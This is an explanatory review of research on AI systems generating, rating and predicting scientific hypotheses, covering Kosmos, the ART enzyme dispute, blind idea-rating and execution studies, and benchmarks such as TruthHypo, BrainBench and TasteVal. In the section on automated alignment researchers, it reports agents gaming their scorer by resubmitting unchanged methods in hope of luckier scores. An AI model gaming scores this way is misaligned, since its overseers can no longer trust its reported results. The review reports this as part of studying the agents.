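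One of Kosmos's better runs has the same weak point. Researchers who had found that cooling protects the brains of mice from injury gave Kosmos measurements of the chemicals in those brains. Its estimates of the 15 largest changes matched the researchers' own almost perfectly. Like the researchers, Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. It went further and ruled out that the brains were making more of them from scratch. The data could not settle this extra conclusion, because they recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and a level can rise because the brain makes more of a chemical or uses less of it.

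In another run, Kosmos revised its hypothesis while investigating why certain neurons, among the first to suffer in Alzheimer's disease, are so vulnerable to ageing. It found that these neurons lose activity in a gene for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. It checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, but nine more had also declined. It then proposed that the fats end up on the outside, where one of them acts as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. A second mouse dataset showed the same decline, and human data showed a similar trend. These checks support the changes in gene activity, but the study did not directly observe immune cells eating the neurons.

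Finding the errors takes experts a lot of time. A typical report contains three or four stories of about 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, a story would contain about five false claims, and if errors were independent, about one story in 300 would contain none. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably pick out the claims that are accurate, novel and significant. Readers can at least start checking from Kosmos's citations.

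### A repeat pattern without a function

Kosmos's account of the neurons includes a proposed function, though it is unproven. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find with no assigned function. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

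The system Anthropic announced, which it named ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a previously known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, sequences stored between repeats guide an enzyme to matching DNA.

The repeats' position beside the enzyme's gene is an observation that anyone with the sequences can check. Human scientists at Anthropic also found that bacteria copied the repeats into short, distinct RNA molecules when such a virus infected them, so the repeats probably have a function. That function was unknown when Anthropic made the announcement, and Anthropic still described it as unknown in a version of the page updated in late October.

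It is disputed whether the observation was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work, but it had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the bioengineer Seth Shipman as saying that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology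 team had no access to them.

These statements can all be true. ART can be new to the literature but already familiar to several laboratories, in which case it would pass a database search for novelty but fail a stricter test. Human direction is a separate issue. Anthropic's technical report describes an initial search without human intervention, then a phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

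If Mestre's team in Copenhagen did see the same repeats, that undermines the claim to have seen them first, but it is also a reason to trust the observation. People likewise took Co-Scientist's match with an unpublished result about viral tails as evidence that its hypothesis was correct.

None of this helps explain what the enzyme does. The comparison with CRISPR suggests the hypothesis that the short RNAs guide the enzyme to matching DNA. Biologists could test this by altering one repeat and checking whether the enzyme's target changes. But they would first need to know that the enzyme is active, and Anthropic's technical report says that the work has "not shown that the RT is active".

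## Research ideas in computer science, carried out and followed up

Many hypotheses in computer science predict that a new method will work better than existing ones, and researchers can test them by running code. They have therefore carried out dozens of ideas, assigned at random, and compared the model's ideas with those of human experts, which the drug studies mostly did not do.

### Ratings of untested ideas

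The comparison of human and model ideas began with reviewers' opinions of them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing their source (24 did both). Every idea was a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy, coding or social bias. For each human idea, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the scores are out of date, but later studies reused the ideas and the method.

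The model wrote 4,000 brief ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons, much as Co-Scientist does, and the top ones went to the reviewers. Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the ideas, including the human ones, in a uniform style. In a small check afterward, experts could tell the human ideas from the model's only half the time, no better than guessing.

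Reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. For feasibility, the model's ideas averaged 6.34 and the human ideas 6.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Because reviews of the same idea are not independent and some reviewers are more generous than others, Si and colleagues tested the novelty result in three ways, counting each review, then each idea, then each reviewer as one data point. The model's advantage was modest but statistically significant in all three tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a random review of a model idea would give a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time.

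The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. So reviewers were comparing a researcher's middling idea with one the model had picked from about 200.

The reviewers also hardly agreed with each other. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averages over a hundred reviews can still differ reliably because individual quirks cancel out, but the rating of any single idea means little. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

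### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by paying 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea from one of them, without learning its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper, which four or five new reviewers scored blind.

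| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the model's ideas ended up worse, because although the human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, none of the differences is significant with only 43 projects. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the differences significant on every measure except novelty, but this exaggerates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project.

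Effectiveness is the closest of the four to correctness, since each idea rested on the hypothesis that its method would beat existing ones. On the reviewers' form, a 3 meant that a method was mostly on par with existing ones and a 5 meant mixed results. Both groups averaged between 3 and 5, so the typical idea from either a person or a model brought no clear improvement. The model's ideas had no advantage over the experts' ideas.

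Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. In the first study, the 24 model ideas scored above the average for the model's 49 top-ranked ideas (6.00 against 5.48 on effectiveness), while the 19 human ideas scored below the human average (4.83 against 5.10). New reviewers might have moved both groups back towards those averages even if nobody had run any experiments. But the model's ideas fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas on effectiveness, and a complete return to the averages would explain only 0.79 of those points. It would also explain less than half of the difference on each of the other measures.

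The rest seems to arise because reviewers could see more after the experiments than before. Beforehand, they often assumed success. One wrote of one of the model's ideas, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards they had results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some of the experiments the model proposed were impossible to run as written, including one on a dataset that does not exist. In six projects, the model had proposed human evaluation of the outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring to save money. Leaving out those six does not change the conclusions.

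Early ratings also failed to identify the better ideas within each group, so using them to decide which projects to fund would have worked about as well as choosing at random. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. The correlation for excitement about the model's ideas was −0.32, though with 24 ideas a value like that could easily arise by chance.

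### Copied ideas that looked new

After execution, the reviewers no longer found the model's ideas more novel than the human ones. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) had already raised doubts about the earlier novelty ratings. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to presume that model-written research was plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals written with the 2024 study's code, four examples published in that study, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. They gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if much of it came from two or three papers without credit.

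Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the people who wrote the supposed sources. These authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for another six, and the total would be 36% if all six were plagiarised. The published counts imply that the authors who replied ruled on 18 accusations and upheld two thirds of them, so a reasonable guess is that four of the other six would also have been upheld, for a total of 32%.

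One of the four published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", received an average overall score of 6 from the reviewers in 2024, well above the average for model ideas. The proposed method estimates how confident a model should be by comparing several of its answers. A 2023 paper had already described the same procedure, but the proposal renamed its parts, calling the "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The reviewers did check for earlier work, and more than a quarter of all reviews in the 2024 study linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not new. But they had about half an hour per review and no particular reason to suspect copying.

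Corrections of this size could erase the model's advantage. On the later study's review form, a novelty score of 1 means essentially identical to existing papers, and a 3 means very similar to existing work. Suppose that 14% of the model's ideas deserved a 1, matching the share of confirmed direct copies, that another 10% deserved a 3, and that the rest kept the average of 5.64. The new average would be

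0.76 × 5.64 + 0.14 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 4.73

which is slightly below the human average of 4.84. But the human average might drop too. Gupta and Pruthi did not ask their experts to hunt for the sources of human proposals, and reviewers in 2024 had described many of those as small changes to known techniques. The study therefore establishes that reviewers miss a good deal of copying, but not that models copy more than people do.

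Automatic checks miss copied ideas too. The 2024 system searched the literature for each proposal and discarded about 1% for resembling an existing paper. Gupta and Pruthi had a model copy proposals from known papers, then tested similar checks on them. Given a proposal and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies. It caught 51% when it had to find the source with a search engine, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the right paper.

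A copied method is also more likely to work than an untried one, since someone has already published results for it. Undetected copying would therefore make a model's ideas look more novel than they are, and its original ideas look correct more often than they are.

### Matching ideas to later papers

LLM judges cost less than experts, but they seem even more swayed by apparent novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that LLM judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred questions taken from real papers. The LLM judges in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* also rated model hypotheses higher on novelty, but the experts' ratings did not support this.

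Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tried to avoid opinions altogether by checking whether anyone later published something similar. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them it started from a particular paper and retrieved related work, all from before June 2023. For the other half it received only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months, using cosine similarity, the text-similarity score that Park and colleagues had suggested for GPT-4's hypotheses. Each paper had an impact score:

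h = 0.6c + 0.4v

Here c is the paper's citation count, rescaled from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if a leading conference accepted the paper and 0 otherwise. Each idea received the highest h among the papers that matched it, or 0 if no paper did.

The ideas based on retrieval averaged 0.297 on HindSight, 2.5 times the average of 0.119 for the others. An LLM judge gave the two groups almost identical overall marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the retrieval-based ideas, those that the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on HindSight, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation for the other group was −0.14, which could be chance. Jiang concluded that such judges overvalue ideas that sound novel, and warned against optimising idea generators for high marks from them.

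The negative correlation partly results from how the measure works. An idea scores well if it resembles what many researchers were about to do, and a judge who rewards departures from the usual direction will tend to mark such ideas down. The measure and the judge could therefore disagree even if both are working as intended. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity, and notes that a good idea scores zero if nobody pursues it within 30 months.

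The 2.5-fold advantage has a related weakness. The median retrieval-based idea scored 0.403, which almost certainly means that it matched a conference paper with very few citations, since acceptance alone is worth 0.4. The score therefore depends largely on whether any one of the matching papers got into a leading conference. Retrieval-based ideas had more chances of this, because they matched nine papers on average and the others matched 3.3. An unremarkable idea in a crowded area could do very well, and giving the model an existing paper to start from may have placed its idea in such an area. A simple control would be to score the starting papers as if they were new ideas. If they did as well as the model's ideas, the model would have contributed nothing that HindSight can detect. The same control would show how far the method rewards copying, because a reworded paper from early 2023 would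 probably resemble the papers that followed from the original.

The size of retrieval's advantage also depends on how similar two texts must be to count as a match. The ratio is 1.1 with a lenient threshold, where nearly everything matches, and 3.8 with the strictest. Retrieval did better at every threshold, so the direction of the result is more certain than the figure of 2.5.

The model may also have been trained on some of the later papers it was meant to anticipate, because its training data ran to December 2023, six months past the date that was supposed to separate the known literature from the future. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but they make leakage possible. IP-Adapter, the paper with 1,397 citations that matched the showcase idea, appeared during this period, in August 2023. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so leakage doesn't obviously explain the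 difference between them, but it does make the matches less impressive as predictions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ideas that match no paper are overlooked or just bad, using newer models and more than 90,000 proposals. The models could search papers up to the end of 2025, and the study compared their proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals covered the ideas in those papers only 18% as much as the papers covered one another's ideas. They often shared a problem with a real paper but seldom a concrete approach. Experts who did not know the sources gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which supports HindSight's assumption that unmatched ideas tend to be weak. But the experts were rating untested proposals, partly on expected success, and the execution study found that such ratings barely predict results.

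Leakage seems to matter less here, because models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than newer models that might have seen the papers. Comparing model proposals with published papers still favors the human ideas, an objection Dahl (2026) made to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), which used the same kind of comparison. Researchers drop many ideas after a failed experiment and reviewers reject others, so published ideas have passed a selection process that the models' first attempts have not. The execution study avoided this problem by carrying out human ideas that had not yet been filtered in this way.

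### When every idea gets a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents hundreds of attempts, whereas each proposal in the studies above had only one. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and following disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, sharing their results throughout.

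Three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, determined the score for each problem. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another gets √(0.64 × 0.16) = 32%, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets zero overall.

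For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. There were also only about four human ideas per problem, compared with roughly 150 scored methods from the agents. If both sides drew independent ideas from the same bell curve, the best of four would be expected to land about 1.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents would win easily without having better ideas on average.

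Such a lead would be partly real, because trying 150 methods turns up better ones, and partly luck in the scoring. Some agents exploited that luck. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. To see whether the lead held without luck, Chen and colleagues tested the top method for each problem on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. It beat the untrained model on all ten problems. This is a much stronger check than any in the execution study's first round, where a high rating was not tested until someone had worked on the idea for a hundred hours.

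Repeated trials also let a system learn from its failures, whereas generating more ideas without feedback does not. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They gave GPT-5 the same number of attempts at speeding up the training of a small language model, either all at once or in rounds with the earlier results in the prompt. GPT-5 did significantly better in rounds, from the second round on. The best recipe from any model in the study, found by Claude Opus 4.5, cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. People competing on a public leaderboard for the same task had reached 2.1 minutes, so a clear score and many attempts help humans too. Si and colleagues also trained a model on the scores of its own ideas. Its average idea improved but its best did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas.

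More recent models compare better with people who can experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave experts and models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Both designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The one-shot rule for humans may therefore not fully explain the agents' advantage in Chen and colleagues' study.

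The 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents could also succeed without novel ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one known approach. In two further runs, an LLM judge blocked every proposal that it did not find surprising, and the resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test, another model improvised conversations to provoke the misbehaviour. There, the more surprising method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Two runs are too few to show whether surprising methods fail more often, but a filter like this makes that easy to test.

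A clear score is useful only to the extent that it measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues had one team work on resisting prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack a model, and scored it on a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where the model got worse. The hypothesis therefore appeared correct on the first benchmark but false or nearly so on the other two. The main runs used several benchmarks to prevent this, yet the winning method on deception did no better in the improvised conversations than a mid-ranked method. All ten winning methods also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, but the declines were too small for the study's safeguard to reject the methods.

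Some research problems, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on these problems could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice.

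## Predicting findings that were withheld or not yet known

Laboratories could use many more hypotheses from language models if a program could identify the false ones before anyone tested them. Evaluators measure this ability with unpublished results or findings published after a model's training data ends, because the model may have memorized established facts. They usually supply the candidate hypotheses too, so most of these tests measure the ability to judge hypotheses rather than generate them.

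### New links between chemicals, genes and diseases

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a test called TruthHypo from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph of relations extracted from biomedical papers. Each of its 2,024 questions pairs a gene with a chemical, a disease or another gene, and the model chooses one of three answers, which for a chemical and a gene are positive correlation, negative correlation and no relation. A relation counted as correct if several papers from 2024 or later reported it, and as new if no paper from before 2023 had linked the pair. A relation first reported in 2023 could therefore pass as new even though the models' training data might include it.

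The paper reports accuracy, which is the share of questions answered with exactly the right label, and a link-level F1 score, which ignores the kind of relation and considers only whether the model noticed that there was one. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of related pairs that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 2,024 pairs, 1,350 (66.7%) are related. A program that always answered "related" would therefore have an F1 of 0.80 (precision 0.667, recall 1), which is higher than the 0.78 GPT-4o scored from memory. Accuracy is the better measure, because always naming the most common relation for each type of pair gets only 41% of the answers right.

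We can also calculate from the published figures how many relations each model proposed and how many of these it got right, including the kind of relation. "With sources" means the model also received entries from the knowledge graph and literature, all from before 2023.

| | Accuracy | Link-level F1 | Relations proposed | Fully correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest relation | 41.0% | 0.80 | 2,024 | 829 | 41% |
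| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 43.2% | 0.80 | 1,966 | 844 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with sources | 39.6% | 0.77 | 1,707 | 657 | 38% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 61.8% | 0.78 | 1,073 | 710 | 66% |
| GPT-4o, with sources | 67.0% | 0.88 | 1,389 | 867 | 62% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, labeled almost every pair as related and barely beat the fixed answer. When given sources, it did worse than the fixed answer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble combining outside information with what they have already learned.

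GPT-4o's accuracy rose when it was given sources, but its hit rate fell. It proposed 316 more relations, of which only 157 more were correct. The shorter list would suit a laboratory better unless it had the capacity to run many experiments.

Both hit rates would be lower in ordinary research, where far fewer than two thirds of candidate pairs are related. Working from memory, GPT-4o gave the right relation for 53% of the related pairs and proposed a relation for 20% of the unrelated ones. At those rates, if only one pair in 20 were related, the hit rate would be about 12%. However, an "unrelated" pair in TruthHypo is one with no recorded relation, so a few of GPT-4o's apparent errors could be real relations that nobody has discovered yet.

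### Checking the reasoning against the literature

Xiong and colleagues also built KnowHD, a program that checks the reasoning behind a hypothesis. A language model first splits the hypothesis and its rationale into single claims. The program then retrieves up to eight passages for each claim from the older literature, along with matching entries from the knowledge graph, and a model decides whether they support the claim. The groundedness of hypothesis h is the share of claims with support:

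G(h) = (1 / |C(h)|) × Σ 1[context(p) ⊨ p], summed over the claims p in C(h)

Here C(h) is the set of claims, context(p) is the material retrieved for claim p, and the bracket equals 1 if that material supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose, for example, that Swanson's fish oil proposal claims that fish oil makes blood less viscous, that viscous blood contributes to Raynaud's syndrome, and that fish oil should therefore help patients with Raynaud's. The literature of 1986 supported the first two claims but not the conclusion, so G = 2/3, or 67%. If we add three textbook facts, such as that fish oil contains omega-3 fatty acids, that Raynaud's affects the fingers, and that blood carries oxygen, G rises to 5/6, or 83%, although the proposal is the same.

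A filter that kept only hypotheses scoring above 80% would reject the short form of Swanson's proposal but accept the padded one. A proposal with two new steps would score lower, while a restatement of known facts could score 100%. Xiong and colleagues found a similar problem among errors with high groundedness scores, some of which merely echoed or paraphrased the material the model was given.

Groundedness tracks accuracy on TruthHypo. With sources, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini got 61.0% of the chemical–gene questions right, but 72.8% of those where its groundedness score was above 80%. Generating five answers to every question and keeping the best grounded one raised the model's overall accuracy to 63.4%, from 59.9% for a single answer. Without sources, a majority vote among the five answers did better than choosing by groundedness. These results don't show how many novel ideas filtering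 by groundedness would discard, because every relation in TruthHypo is equally new by the test's definition.

The researchers also tried the filter on free-form hypotheses. They made 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and asked two experts which was more likely to be true. The experts chose the well-grounded one 59% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.027 implies, because that value matches a one-sided test on 108 independent judgements, while the two experts judged the same 54 pairs and agreed on 80% of them. The experts were also judging by plausibility, which a well-supported rationale would increase whether or not the conclusion was true.

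### Recognising the real result

TruthHypo's questions concern relations between two named things. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested predictions about whole experiments. Their benchmark, BrainBench, contains 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, each paired with a copy in which neuroscientists had changed the outcome but kept the text coherent. The task is to pick the original. The researchers did not ask the models for an answer. They measured each version's perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text unsurprising, and counted the lower one as the model's choice:

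perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × log D(t₁ … tₘ))

As before, D is the model's probability distribution and m is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the most expert fifth of human answers to each question raised the human average to just 66.2%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models also did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods to judge the results. Both people and models were right more often when they were more confident. The difficulty of a question for people correlated only weakly with its difficulty for models (0.15), which suggests that combining the two could do better than either alone.

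*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) later reported that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. A model can therefore do well without processing an abstract in anything like the order a person would. It may have learned which methods, brain regions and outcomes tend to occur together. These patterns can be real knowledge about the brain, but they would help least with results that break them, which are often the results scientists most want to predict.

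BrainBench's models did better before developers tuned them for conversation, and Luo and colleagues suspected that the tuning interferes with scientific inference. A model's probabilities may therefore contain information that its stated judgements leave out. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* examined this possibility in 2026 with 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. Each paper had sixteen candidate hypotheses, so a random choice would be right 6.25% of the time. GPT-5 put the paper's own hypothesis first 16.6% of the time when prompted to rank them. Seven open models averaged 33.1% when the researchers ranked the candidates by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

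The paper also reports a variant that averaged the logits of the tokens in the hypothesis instead of using their probabilities. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every possible token before rescaling them into probabilities that add up to 1. With this method, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, reached 53.1%, but that was the best of 14 combinations of model and method, picked after the fact. Another small model, Gemma 2 2B, fell from 35.2% to 13.5%.

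One comparison in the paper understates GPT-5's performance because GPT-5 had to return only its top five hypotheses, and the researchers counted a correct hypothesis outside those five as last. Under this scoring, the correct hypothesis beat a given distractor in only 37.4% of GPT-5's rankings, below the 50% expected by chance. If the correct hypotheses outside the top five had been spread evenly over the remaining eleven places, the figure would be about 57%, still well below the 69% to 74% that the open models reached with ordinary probabilities.

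Probabilities may have an advantage partly because they favour fluent prose. Domain experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may be more fluent than the distractors, and the paper acknowledges that its design cannot separate fluency from plausibility. It seems suspicious that a one-billion-parameter model did best, since scientific knowledge should grow with model size. A simple check would be to rewrite all sixteen hypotheses in a uniform style, as the researchers did in the 2024 comparison of human and model ideas. GPT-5 also received only one prompt, which told it to rank all sixteen and then return five, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

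### Which method will work better

In computer science, measured performance can settle which of two ideas was better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and counted the method that won on more of them as the better one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a program for retrieving papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's training data.

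The fine-tuned system chose correctly 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 51.9%, and Wen and colleagues describe models like it as no better than random guessing. That description is slightly too harsh, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong unless it was the same both times. Under this rule, guessing separately each time would score 25%, while guessing once per question and repeating that guess would score 50%. The untuned models' answers may have reflected some information about the methods but changed easily with the order.

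The fine-tuned system could have learned to pick the newer method, because a paper's own method usually beats the older ones it is compared with. Wen and colleagues checked for this by measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the newer method won and pairs where the older one won, and found similar accuracy on both. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which had little effect on the system's predictions.

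For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The system's long-run accuracy on such pairs could be from about 50% to 77%, so its lead over the experts is uncertain. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each judgement. The system later got 63.6% right on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, some generated by AI. These are closer to the ideas a laboratory would need to choose between, because no author or reviewer had yet selected them for publication.

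Two projects extend this work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards and found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at forecasting which idea would succeed. It has not yet shown that using these models to shortlist ideas leads to better research. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* by reconstructing 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelling them with the reviewers' soundness scores. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can anticipate reviewers' opinions of a method, and a sound method can still fail to improve on existing ones.

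### Judged by results or by researchers

Results from two benchmarks, TasteVal and TASTE, seem to conflict on how good the newest models are at choosing research. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than the best experts in TasteVal, but the best model in TASTE did clearly worse than the researchers.

TasteVal scores a submission on data that neither the model nor the expert has seen. A weak idea uses some of the budget, but the model sees the result and can try something else. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict results without running anything. For each of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, they gave the models a description of the experiment and the scores of the experiments before it. They divided the error in the predicted score by the typical change in score between earlier experiments in that run. If scores had typically changed by 0.04 and a prediction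 was off by 0.02, the scaled error would be 0.5.

Predicting no change from the last score gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would average at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The models' average error was about halfway between these two figures. They could therefore partly predict which experiments would help, but they still had to run the experiments to know.

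The models owed some of their success on TasteVal to having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function from the models on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The experts still had the scoring function, and with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant, but one would expect such a drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human researchers measured how much a score varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

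Success on TasteVal did not require new ideas either. A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how they related to the literature and found no new components in any of them, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Human submissions also had no new components; 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' judgments of research proposals with those of experienced researchers, rather than with experimental results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark includes the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. A model was correct if it preferred the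 same proposal as the researchers.

Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and two other frontier models at the time, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. The interval around each score is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been close to guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77% of the time.

The human figure of 77% depends on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and the filter for confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with large differences in score raised it further. These steps make the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When researchers carried out ideas in natural language processing, ratings given beforehand hardly predicted the results, so a model that disagrees with the researchers in *TASTE*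 could be right. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 could not search the web.

The two results are compatible because a model can be good at improving a score through repeated experiments but poor at guessing which proposal a group of experts will like. Neither benchmark closely matches the situation of a biologist choosing which of fifty hypotheses to spend a month testing in the laboratory. The biologist will eventually get an objective result, as in TasteVal, but must choose without the dozens of quick trials.

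### Testing a hypothesis on data that already exist

Some hypotheses have consequences that scientists can check in public datasets before starting an experiment. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that automates such checks. One agent proposes a consequence of the hypothesis and a statistical test for it. This agent can see a dataset's column names but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on the result. An LLM judge then discards tests that have little to do with the hypothesis. For each remaining test, another agent writes the code and obtains a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

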